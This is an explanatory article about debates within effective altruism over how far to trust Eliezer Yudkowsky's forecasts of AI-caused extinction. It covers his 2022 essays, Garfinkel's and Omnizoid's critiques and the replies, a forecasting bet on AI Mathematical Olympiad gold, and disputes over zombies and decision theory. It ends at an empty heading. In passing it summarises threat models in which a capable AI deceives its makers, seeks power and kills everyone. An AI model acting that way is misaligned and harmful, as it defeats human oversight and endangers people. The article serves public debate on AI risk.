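# Effective altruist critiques of Eliezer Yudkowsky's credibility on AI risk

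## Yudkowsky's forecast and the question of deferring to him

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and researcher who argues that advanced artificial intelligence will kill everyone if people build it with anything like present methods. In 2000 he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that spent most of its history on theoretical research into making very capable AI safe. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than almost anyone to develop and spread the worry about extinction from AI. Since 2022, people who largely share that worry have argued publicly about how far to trust his judgement of how big the danger is.

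In 1996 Yudkowsky published a manifesto for getting as fast as possible to the "singularity", the point at which machines smarter than people remake the world. According to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), he took it back in about 2003, after concluding that an AI able to improve itself would more likely bring extinction than utopia. His institute, originally called the Singularity Institute, at first meant to build such an AI itself.

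Most of the people in this dispute belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them consider AI one of the most urgent problems, and they debate it on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Yudkowsky founded another site, LessWrong, in 2009 for essays on how to reason better. Its regulars call themselves rationalists, and many of them are also effective altruists. Many first read his ideas about AI as teenagers or students in the Sequences, a long series of blog posts that also covers physics, ethics and the philosophy of mind.

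### Two essays in 2022

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and that no one else was on course to solve it either. Humanity's chance of survival, he said, was now so small that doubling it would still leave it at roughly zero. He suggested that, since survival was out of reach, people should aim to help humanity die with a little more dignity.

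Yudkowsky measures dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so every doubling of the odds adds one point. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about as much dignity as raising it from 33% to 50%. This gives people a reason to keep working even when the absolute chance hardly moves.

Yudkowsky did not advise giving up, although the essay's title could suggest that he did. In its question-and-answer section, he rejected the idea that dignity meant accepting death quietly, because that would not improve the odds of survival. He admitted that he was resting more and trying a little less hard than he once had. Much of the essay warns that despair might tempt people to stake everything on a scheme they know to be hopeless, lie to keep spirits up, or break ethical rules for a long shot. He thought that if he was wrong about something basic in a way that improved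 the odds, the people able to take advantage of it would be those who had kept seeing the situation accurately.

Yudkowsky published the forecast on April Fools' Day, which made it harder to tell whether he was serious. In the post's last exchange, an imagined reader asks whether the whole thing is a joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then tells the reader to decide which world to live in by working out what is true. His writing over the following months leaves little doubt that he meant the forecast.

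Some readers accepted the forecast, at least for the sake of argument, but disliked the advice. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, took it as given that the odds were bad and that people should try to improve them, but called the talk of dignity "demotivating and depressing". Other readers were frightened. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, wrote in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that this reaction was understandable, given who was speaking. The forecast was hard to ignore because it came from the man who had persuaded many of these readers to take the problem seriously, and it carried the name of the institute he had set up to solve it.

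On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky followed with his reasons in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. In 43 numbered points, he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the full range of human abilities, would kill everyone on the present path. He would settle for a powerful system that did one vital job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not call alignment impossible in principle, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

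But nobody has the textbook, and in Yudkowsky's view nobody gets a second attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a system able to kill everyone has to be safe the first time it runs at that level, which he calls the "first critical try". Tests on weaker systems are of limited help because some faults appear only in more capable ones. For example, testing a system that can't plan a deception won't show how a more capable one would deceive people. He also thought a fast takeoff likely, with AI going from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days to months rather than years or decades, and he expected many safeguards to fail at about the same time when that happened. Waiting would not solve the problem either, because five more groups would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, he wrote.

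These arguments describe how things could go wrong, and Yudkowsky does not calculate a probability from them. A reader can accept most of the list and still be far from certain of disaster, because near-certainty also requires that nobody finds a way around the problems. He conceded that some of his analysis was bound to be mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". People attribute a figure of 99% or so to him based on the tone of these essays and remarks he has made in person. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalled that at their first meeting Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing him at 99.5 percent.

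### What it means to defer

A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it. "P(doom)" is the half-joking name for a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably large catastrophe. Deferring to someone means moving one's own belief or action towards theirs because of who they are, beyond what their arguments support. If a reader raises their P(doom) to 40% because they find the arguments in *AGI Ruin* persuasive, and then to 60% because Yudkowsky wrote it, only the second increase is deference.

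Suppose a newcomer has no firm opinion and knows the estimates of five informed people: 99% from Yudkowsky, and 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% from four others. A plain average is 37%. Without Yudkowsky it is 21%. If the newcomer gives him half the weight and splits the rest evenly among the others, it is 60%. The answer changes with the newcomer's opinion of Yudkowsky's authority, even though the newcomer has learned nothing new about AI.

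Besides deciding how much weight to give Yudkowsky's view, a newcomer has to judge his calibration, which is how well his stated credences match how often such claims turn out true. Of the things a well-calibrated person believes at 90%, about nine in ten happen. An overconfident person's credences are too extreme. A newcomer who thinks Yudkowsky insightful but overconfident might still give him half the weight but treat his 99% as if it were 80%, which lowers the combined estimate from 60% to about 51%. Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can check his calibration on that claim, but people can look at his track record, meaning how well his past predictions and arguments have held up.

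The five numbers may also represent different kinds of belief. A person's inside view is what they conclude from their own reasoning, while their all-things-considered view also takes into account the disagreement of others. Yudkowsky tends to state his inside view, and cautious people often state their all-things-considered view. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo warned against favouring those who report all-things-considered credences, because this creates a circle in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring. In the example, the 10% and the 20% might come from two people who had each adjusted towards the other, and an average would then count some of the same thinking twice.

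Beginners still have decent reasons to defer to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel, who thinks the forecast is far too high, grants that Yudkowsky has probably spent more time on AI risk than anyone else. Yudkowsky developed many of the first arguments when hardly any academics took the subject seriously. Few beginners can check 43 technical claims on their own, so it is hard for them to avoid trusting somebody to some extent.

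Yudkowsky does not ask for this trust. As Garfinkel points out, he has written extensively so that people can judge his views on their merits, and he has often voiced concern about people deferring too much. He told readers of *AGI Ruin* that agreeing with his list would not make them alignment researchers, and that they would need to be able to write such a list themselves, unprompted. But a few lines later he complained that after twenty-one years he was still the one writing it, and concluded that humanity had "only one gamepiece" able to do so. He also wrote that funders could not tell good alignment work from bad without his supervision. Anyone who believes these claims has a strong reason to defer to him, whether or not he wants them to.

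### The critics

Before Garfinkel's post appeared, the pseudonymous LessWrong user Jotto999 had criticized Yudkowsky's reputation as a forecaster. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) argues that such a reputation requires predictions that are registered in advance, worded so that everybody can agree whether they came true, expressed in numbers, and numerous enough to rule out luck and cherry-picking. Yudkowsky had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, for being slow to see how fast AI was moving, but he had not entered forecasts of his own for comparison. He had explained that naming particular years did harm, that putting his intuitions into numbers might make them worse, and that talk of timelines was bad for people's mental health. Jotto999 found this unconvincing, arguing that practice improves numerical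 forecasts and that Yudkowsky does not seem to be protecting people's mental health when he regularly tells them they are doomed. The post does credit Yudkowsky with agreeing to bets on AI with the economist Bryan Caplan and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

This criticism is fair but limited. If Yudkowsky has no scorable record, nobody can use one to show that he is badly calibrated either. A commenter under the post also pointed out that few people in the community have a significant forecasting record, so the complaint is less specific to Yudkowsky than the post implies.

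Garfinkel relied on the evidence available, a handful of old predictions and arguments that he openly described as cherry-picked. He concluded only that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on it. He himself put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of per cent, which he said was already extremely high, though he called his view volatile. He worried that newcomers, who may not know how widely opinion varies, were picking up something near 100% from one famous person, or from others who had picked it up from him. He thought this could make them anxious, distort their choice of what to work on, and make the whole field look irrational.

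The second well-known critique, *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023), came from Omnizoid, then a philosophy undergraduate who wrote the blog Bentham's Bulldog. He wrote as a disillusioned fan. About two years earlier, while still at school, he had read Yudkowsky "religiously" and built a debate case on Yudkowsky's account of quantum physics. He still thought Yudkowsky had probably done more good than harm by warning about AI. Omnizoid claimed no expertise on AI and relied largely on Garfinkel there, drawing his own evidence from Yudkowsky's views on consciousness, decision theory and animal minds. But his conclusion went much further than Garfinkel's. He argued that when Yudkowsky disagrees with the experts on a subject, his disagreement is "virtually no evidence" about who is right.

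| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2022 | Yudkowsky posts "Death with Dignity" |
| By 3 June 2022 | Jotto999 criticises his claims to forecasting skill |
| 5 June 2022 | Yudkowsky posts *AGI Ruin* |
| 19 June 2022 | Garfinkel posts on deference |
| 27 August 2023 | Omnizoid posts his critique on the EA Forum and LessWrong |

### What Yudkowsky says now

Yudkowsky has not become more optimistic about alignment, but his public claim is now conditional. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, says that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". He and his co-authors would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They also think a sufficiently aggressive policy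 response can avert the catastrophe.

That is a change of emphasis from *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that an agreement among the major powers to hold back would only buy time unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. By its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) had made public communication and policy its top priority. It had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

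The condition matters when comparing Yudkowsky's number with other people's. Someone who is 99% sure that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, but who sees a one-in-three chance that governments prevent it from being built, has a P(doom) of about 66%. Quoting 99% as that person's overall forecast would overstate it by about 33 percentage points.

Yudkowsky sounds as sure as ever of the conditional claim. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, he likened his confidence to a physicist's about rocks falling off cliffs. In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, by giving away a thousand electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

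## Garfinkel's case from past predictions, and the replies

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference on the size of AI risk than any other intelligent person who has studied the subject for years. He still recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments. He cites six examples that he thinks show Yudkowsky has an "at best fairly mixed" record in forecasting technology and a habit of stating dramatic views too confidently.

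### Nanotechnology and the first AI project

In an essay last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, machinery that can build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it could destroy the planet and that someone would almost certainly misuse it on purpose, so he expected humanity to either build a superintelligence first or wipe itself out. Garfinkel understands this belief to have been a major reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. He chose the example because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's present forecast about AI, which is also a confident and unusual belief that a new technology will soon kill everyone.

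Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Yudkowsky was barely twenty at the time, and compared the exercise to digging up somebody's old school essays. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel rejected Habryka's comparison because very few people that age conclude that a technology is about to kill everyone, found an organisation to deal with it and spend years working there. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, agreed that this was unusual but counted it in Yudkowsky's favour, since he thought it worse to hold such a belief and do nothing. Bensinger may be right about that, but acting on a belief does not make it better founded, and Garfinkel's complaint was about Yudkowsky's confidence.

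Bensinger made the better point that Yudkowsky's error was about timing. He thought Yudkowsky had been about as overconfident about when nanotechnology would arrive as K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made it famous, though he added that deferring to a mistaken expert is no excuse. Nobody has built the technology, so the claim that it would lead to extinction is untested. This limits what the example can show about Yudkowsky's AI forecast, because he is far surer of what superintelligence would do than of when it will come.

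The second example is from about 2001, when the institute's best guess was that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It was also sponsoring Flare, a new programming language that would, according to its documentation, solve problems that no other language realistically could. In 2005 Yudkowsky still believed that his theory of AI might let a very small team of brilliant people build such an AI. As far as Garfinkel could tell, nobody has built anything significant on this work since.

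Habryka pointed out that Garfinkel had left out the institute's caveat that the date was "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who has followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, had found Flare ludicrous even then, but said that almost no effort went into it. He defended the theory by arguing that Yudkowsky had never denied that other methods could produce AI, only that they could easily be made safe. Bensinger conceded the most, calling the example a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's reasoning at that age. The idea that the institute's first untested plan would produce AGI seemed to him "very dumb".

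Yudkowsky's predicted date has held up better than his plan. Another commenter noted that in 1999 he gave 2020 as the most realistic year for an AI that could improve itself past human level. Almost everyone else then would have put the chance of that happening in the 2020s near zero. He was too early, but probably closer than they were. The example is therefore much stronger evidence against his confidence in his own technical ideas than against his sense of how fast the field might move.

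### The debate with Robin Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how advanced AI would arrive, in what is known as the "FOOM debate", after a slang word for a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky described a "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small programming team finds some deep new insights, writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and sets off an intelligence explosion. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated two other sources of progress, computing power and what Hanson called content, which roughly means data.

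Garfinkel found Yudkowsky's reasons much too weak for such an extreme prediction. Yudkowsky had argued that a person's genes take up less than a gigabyte, that the brain does not look very complicated compared with an operating system, that a small difference in design separates human minds from those of chimpanzees, and that natural selection produced the human mind despite being a simple process. Garfinkel was willing to grant that about ten million lines of code might be enough for a system with a person's abilities, but computing power could still be the main obstacle to building one. Yudkowsky's other reasons similarly suggest that good design matters, but they don't show that a small team with ordinary computers could find and run such a design.

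One of Garfinkel's figures is misleading on its own. He writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>) in little more than a week. The number came from Hanson, and Yudkowsky answered that it didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected the AI to take some years to reach a critical point, and then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology. Garfinkel quotes this answer in a footnote and rightly says that even ten orders of magnitude would be an extreme prediction.

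The commenters disagreed about who had won the debate. Habryka wrote that even Paul Christiano thought Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. Christiano corrected him, saying that Hanson's dates for AI looked bad, but that the world looked more like Hanson's picture on whether progress would be gradual and widely spread. Branwen was amazed that anybody could look at a decade of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and see a win for Hanson. He pointed to very simple general designs of a few dozen lines of code that had replaced whole fields of specialised programs of the kind Hanson favoured. Hanson had also praised CYC, a project that Garfinkel himself calls a clear dead end.

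Christiano and Branwen were mostly judging different things, so both can be right. Yudkowsky better predicted how simple and general the successful designs would be, and Hanson better predicted what it would take to make them work. Bensinger sided with Branwen overall, but even he thought Yudkowsky had underestimated the computing power needed and overemphasized self-improvement.

The gradualist position has also moved since 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over that side from Hanson while still giving a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that AI could easily go from a tiny share of intellectual work to a large majority "over a few years". Habryka described Yudkowsky as expecting takeoff to last weeks or months, Christiano single-digit years and Hanson decades,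 though Christiano thought his own view was close to Hanson's.

Powerful AI now looks unlikely to come from a small team in a basement. In 2022 Garfinkel could already point to the huge amounts of computing power and data behind a decade of progress. A small team might still find a method that needs far fewer resources, but the most capable systems so far have come from large companies with enormous amounts of hardware.

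AI could speed up its own development whether a large firm or a small team built it. How sudden the result would be depends on the size of the speed-up. If AI doubled the pace of research, four years of progress would take two. That is much slower than a jump within days, and it fits Christiano's forecast of a few years at least as well. But the speed-up could keep growing as better AI made research faster still. The record so far is therefore evidence against the predictions of a small team and modest computers, but it doesn't settle how sudden the later stages will be.

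### Arguments that Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky overrated

Garfinkel next turns to the case for AI risk that Yudkowsky had developed by the early 2010s. Yudkowsky recalls that his credence in doom was then "around the 50% range". Garfinkel thinks the case had important gaps and did not justify a credence that high, largely because it assumed a fast takeoff that many researchers later came to doubt.

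Habryka thought the arguments were good enough, and that Yudkowsky had probably been underconfident, since his own credence in doom was above 50%. At first he also denied that the arguments depended on a fast takeoff. Garfinkel replied with a list of premises Yudkowsky had given Bryan Caplan in 2016, including that AI might gain ability very rapidly. Habryka then agreed that the arguments need a takeoff of between a week and ten years, and that the situation would look very different if AI spent more than five years at around human level. He saw little difference between a week and a year, because either would leave people too little time.

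Branwen objected that many of the researchers whose doubts Garfinkel cited would not be working on AI safety without Yudkowsky. Branwen also argued that if a slight retreat from Yudkowsky's views counts against him, the much larger movement towards them since the 1990s should count for him. Garfinkel replied by imagining someone who, in 2020, put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their own estimates, but not to anything like 50%. Garfinkel's point was that this person may have noticed something others missed and still have been badly overconfident.

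Nobody can score this example as they can a predicted date for nanotechnology, because whether Yudkowsky's 50% looks like foresight or overconfidence depends on how strong the reader finds the early arguments. A newcomer who can't judge those arguments therefore learns little from the example about how far to trust him.

Garfinkel's fifth example has the same difficulty. In a 2016 introduction to AI risk, Yudkowsky relied heavily on "coherence arguments". These start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between gambles. If a person's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, outcomes can be scored by a utility function *u* so that the person prefers gamble A to gamble B exactly when A has the higher expected value of *u*. Someone who breaks the conditions, for example by preferring apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, may pay for a series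 of swaps and end up with the fruit they started with.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to the argument that an intelligent AI will be more consistent than people are, so it will look as though it is maximising a utility function, and so it will seek power and resources as a means to its ends. The theorem that consistent behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function puts almost no limit on what the function rewards. A machine that only blinks a light maximises a function that scores blinking above everything else, and it has no reason to seek power.

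Commenting on Garfinkel's post, Shah said he had not refuted every argument of this kind. In one version, people will build AI systems to achieve things, so the systems may well have separate beliefs and goals, and bad goals could then be dangerous. Shah was more sympathetic to this version, though much less so than Yudkowsky appears to be. He thought most listeners would take the bad argument from the 2016 talk, but that a speaker with the better one in mind might have given the same talk after cutting the details. Habryka denied that Yudkowsky had ever treated the theorem as sufficient. The remaining complaint is mostly about how clearly Yudkowsky explained himself and has very little to do with his forecasting.

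### Whether he has owned up

Garfinkel's last point is that, as far as he knows, Yudkowsky has not publicly taken these mistakes into account. Garfinkel knew that Yudkowsky had disowned his early work, but he remembered the essays about it as explaining why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about misaligned AI, not why he had been so sure about nanotechnology or his own project.

Bensinger answered that Yudkowsky had written about 20,000 words on his change of mind, in essays such as "My Childhood Death Spiral" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", and asked which error Garfinkel still wanted him to discuss. Habryka added that Yudkowsky still believes the disputed arguments, so he could hardly apologise for them honestly. Habryka also found a later dialogue in which Yudkowsky makes fun of "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had expected a nanotechnology war before 2015.

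Yudkowsky has admitted the early errors more than once and without sparing himself. Garfinkel had been looking more narrowly for an account of what Yudkowsky learned from those failed forecasts about how confident to be in his present one, and nobody in the thread gave one.

### What a list of misses can show

Garfinkel granted that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky than his cherry-picked examples. He thought cherry-picking was fair because Yudkowsky is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. But a list of misses means little without the number of predictions it came from. If two people each make a hundred claims at 90% confidence, a perfectly calibrated person will get about ten wrong, while an overconfident person who is right only 70% of the time will get about thirty wrong. A critic could take six bad misses from either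 record, and the two lists might look the same.

One commenter imagined hiring an investigator to find every bad thing done by Alice, who has a reputation for goodness. The investigator would find something, but if the list was milder than people expected, they should think better of her. Habryka was confident that he could write a more damaging post about any other leading effective altruist. Nobody in the thread tried to, although Garfinkel's thesis depends on that comparison, because he claims that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than other informed people. Richard Ngo pointed out that some of those people have clean records only because they never made any big claims.

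Forecasts of extinction are also hard to score, because nobody would survive to score a correct one. A commenter concluded that humanity's survival past 2010 should not count against Yudkowsky at all. Another replied with a story about two captives. One is 99% sure that a device in the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of going off each minute. After twelve hours without an explosion, his friend has good reason to doubt him. The first commenter was right to concede the point. If one person had put extinction by 2010 at 90% and another at 1%, survival was about ten times as likely on the second view (99% against 10%), so survival is evidence against the first.

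Humanity's survival is therefore evidence against a particular extinction forecast. But every extinction forecast whose date has passed has failed, whoever made it and however sensible it was, so such failures can't show that Yudkowsky is worse at forecasting than anyone else. The date he gave for nanotechnology is easier to use as evidence, because people could have seen the technology arrive before it killed anyone.

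In a follow-up comment, Garfinkel accepted much of the criticism. He called his central thesis "importantly under-supported" because he had never worked out how to weigh Yudkowsky's failed predictions against his long experience and early insights. He said he should have either defended the thesis or presented the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also said he would add caveats to the coherence example or drop it, and clarified that he was not claiming a consensus against fast takeoff.

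While reading old papers and mailing lists, Garfinkel had formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He chose the first examples that came to mind, then realised that he could not show they were the main ones. Showing this would have made the list much stronger, because a person has only a few guiding beliefs in a lifetime. He still stood by the charge of "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions". The nanotechnology forecast, the plan to build AGI and the small team in the basement support that charge, although two of the three come from the same few years of Yudkowsky's youth.

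### The Mathematical Olympiad forecasts

Comparing two people's forecasts of the same event avoids most of these problems. In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano forecast whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's top school-age mathematicians. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave a gold medal an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, which under his rule was usually problem 6.

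Christiano set out stricter conditions on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The developers had to finish the system before the contest, and it had to work within the normal 4.5 hours a day and would get no partial credit. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) recounts that experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in July 2025, just enough for gold. A commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that the market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed the result. The harder forecast was not met that year, as all the models failed problem 6, according to the EA Forum post *hurtling through 2026*.

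Yudkowsky gave what happened a 16% probability and Christiano gave it 8%, so the result should double trust in Yudkowsky relative to Christiano. Someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, which raises Yudkowsky's share of their combined weight from 50% to about 67%. Someone who had trusted Christiano four times as much as Yudkowsky should now trust Christiano twice as much, which raises Yudkowsky's share from 20% to about 33%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84%, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour.

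Christiano moved this doubling from the body of his post to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question carefully, and Christiano described his own number as mostly an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Both had also thought gold unlikely. A commenter who gave it a 30% chance earned nearly twice as much credit as Yudkowsky by the same calculation. Epoch AI adds that luck was involved, since the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

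The result still favours Yudkowsky on a question related to the Hanson debate. Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, or by somewhat less if the hardest problem remained unsolved. He and Yudkowsky had trouble finding other disagreements that events would settle before the end of the world. One forecast about a mathematics contest is not enough to establish anyone's calibration, and it is not direct evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would kill people.

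## Omnizoid's case from philosophy, and the replies

Omnizoid tested Yudkowsky's judgement on subjects where readers can examine the arguments without waiting for events. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, he writes that Yudkowsky sounds persuasive about quantum physics, which Omnizoid knows nothing about, but unreasonable on almost every subject Omnizoid has studied. He infers that Yudkowsky is probably no more reliable on subjects his readers can't check. A LessWrong commenter compared this to "Gell-Mann amnesia", the habit of noticing mistakes in a newspaper story about one's own field and then trusting the rest of the paper.

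Omnizoid makes most of his philosophical arguments himself, but on AI he relies mostly on Garfinkel. He also quotes Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning and thinks Yudkowsky is badly overconfident. Part of Cannell's complaint concerns the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The closer the brain is to that limit, the less a machine can improve on the brain's energy efficiency. Omnizoid admits that he doesn't know what the limit is, so he is trusting Cannell over Yudkowsky on this point.

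### Zombies

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that is identical to a person, atom for atom, and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. The philosopher David Chalmers uses zombies to argue against physicalism, the view that the physical facts settle all the facts, including those about consciousness. A world of zombies seems to involve no contradiction, so it seems possible. If physicalism were true, such a world would be impossible, because copying all the physical facts would copy the experiences too. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) illustrates Chalmers's view with a superintelligent being that knows the position of every particle in some region but would still have to be told, as an extra fact, that the people there have experiences.

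People who reject physicalism disagree about what consciousness does. Interactionists think it is non-physical and affects the body. Epiphenomenalists think the brain produces it but it has no effects. Russellian monists think it belongs to the inner nature of matter, while physics describes only how matter behaves.

In *Zombies! Zombies?*, Yudkowsky argues against epiphenomenalism, the idea that consciousness has no effects. If it had none, people's experiences would play no part in causing them to talk about them. Zombie philosophers would write the same books about consciousness, and it would be an astonishing coincidence that the human versions were accurate. This is a serious objection, but Yudkowsky also writes that people infer from zombies that consciousness is something beyond the physical, and that "the standard term for this position" is epiphenomenalism. He insists that this is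 not a straw man and refers readers to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. According to its entry on zombies, people who accept them may be interactionists.

Chalmers commented under the essay that Yudkowsky had confused two claims: (Z) zombies are logically possible, and (E) epiphenomenalism is true, meaning that consciousness plays no causal role. "I endorse Z, but I don't endorse E," he wrote. Even if Yudkowsky had refuted epiphenomenalism, people persuaded by the zombie argument could still choose between the other two views.

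To explain how an interactionist can accept zombies, Omnizoid imagines Casper, an undetectable spirit who occasionally wishes a planet away. Removing Casper would save the planets. But one can imagine a world without him in which the same planets vanish at the same moments because of some extra law of nature. The two worlds are physically identical, even though Casper causes the disappearances in his.

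Yudkowsky replied to Omnizoid on the EA Forum in 2023. He argued that a zombie has all the physical causes of a person's behaviour and talks about consciousness just as people do, so whatever it lacks can't be among the causes of that talk. He denied having said that philosophers openly derive epiphenomenalism from zombies, but thought they were confused about what the thought experiment shows. Omnizoid answered that another law could have the same effects in the zombie world as consciousness has in this one, and that "standard term" was a false report of what philosophers say even if Yudkowsky's argument worked.

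Omnizoid is right about the report, and Yudkowsky's later explanation doesn't fit his original sentence well. Yudkowsky's argument is harder to dismiss. One LessWrong commenter asked why, if an extra law could produce all of Casper's effects, people shouldn't take that law to be the real one and consciousness to be an addition with no effects, which would be epiphenomenalism again. On the EA Forum, a commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed that Yudkowsky had made the mistake but called it subtle. He said many philosophers of mind think that zombies do lead to epiphenomenalism once some plausible assumptions are added. Omnizoid conceded that he had exaggerated in saying no undergraduate would make the mistake.

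So Yudkowsky misdescribed his opponents, but nobody in the exchange showed that his physicalism is wrong, and many philosophers share it. He was also far too sure of himself. He dismissed philosophy as "too slow" because philosophers still debate zombies, and he has listed people with "some doubt about physicalism" among those who couldn't follow his reasoning.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may also run elsewhere, for example in the mind of someone predicting the choice. Under FDT, people should choose the output that leads to the best results across every place the procedure runs.

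In Newcomb's problem, a very good predictor offers a person two boxes. Box B holds $1,000. Box A holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only A, and nothing if the predictor expected them to take both. Causal decision theory recommends the act that causes the best results. Here that is taking both, because the money is already in place and B adds $1,000 either way. FDT recommends taking only A. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, people who take one box average *p* × $1,000,000, and people who take both average (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box pays more on average when *p* is above 50.05%.

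FDT looks much worse in a case by the philosopher William MacAskill, which Omnizoid quotes. A person must take one of two boxes. Right costs $100, and Left is free but may contain a bomb. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put a bomb in Left only if she expected the person to take Right. She has left a note saying that she expected Right and that the bomb is in Left. FDT still recommends Left. This makes some sense before the prediction, because a person certain to choose Left saves $100 with only a 10<sup>−24</sup> risk of burning to death. But this person has read the note and knows that the bomb is there.

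The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same kind of objection about blackmail. Under FDT, victims should not pay, even when paying is cheap and the threat is terrible, because blackmailers seldom target people who refuse. "How is that even relevant? You are being blackmailed," Schwarz writes. He also imagines a man who knows that having a child would make him miserable, but whose father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, so under FDT he should have the child. A LessWrong commenter called this case unfair because it specifically penalises FDT, and suggested a version in which the father follows whatever theory the son does.

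Another defender said that FDT tries to answer an engineer's question, which is what decision rule to build into an agent so that it does best over its lifetime. Omnizoid replied that philosophers are asking what it is rational to do once the agent faces the choice. He agreed that it can be wise to commit in advance to refusing blackmail, but thought that a victim who has made no such commitment should obviously pay. The two sides therefore agree on much of what is useful to commit to in advance, and much of their dispute is about what to call rational. If Yudkowsky thinks that answering the engineer's question also answers the philosophers' question, as Omnizoid alleges, he has misdescribed the debate, though less plainly than he did with zombies.

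FDT is a minority view. Omnizoid reports that about three quarters of decision theorists would take both boxes. But his verdict that the theory is "totally bankrupt" is hard to reconcile with its reception. Schwarz had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and thought it might be publishable after revision. The commenter with the doctorate called that an exceptional achievement for people with no formal training in philosophy, though Omnizoid pointed out that the other reviewer had rejected the paper. A related paper defending FDT, by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, later appeared in a leading philosophy journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*. Although Yudkowsky was not an author and publication doesn't make FDT correct, cranks rarely publish in journals of that standing.

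Omnizoid also says that he knows much less about decision theory than about zombies and is mostly quoting people who know more. Decision theory is therefore a weaker example for his argument, which began with the subjects he could check himself.

### Animal consciousness

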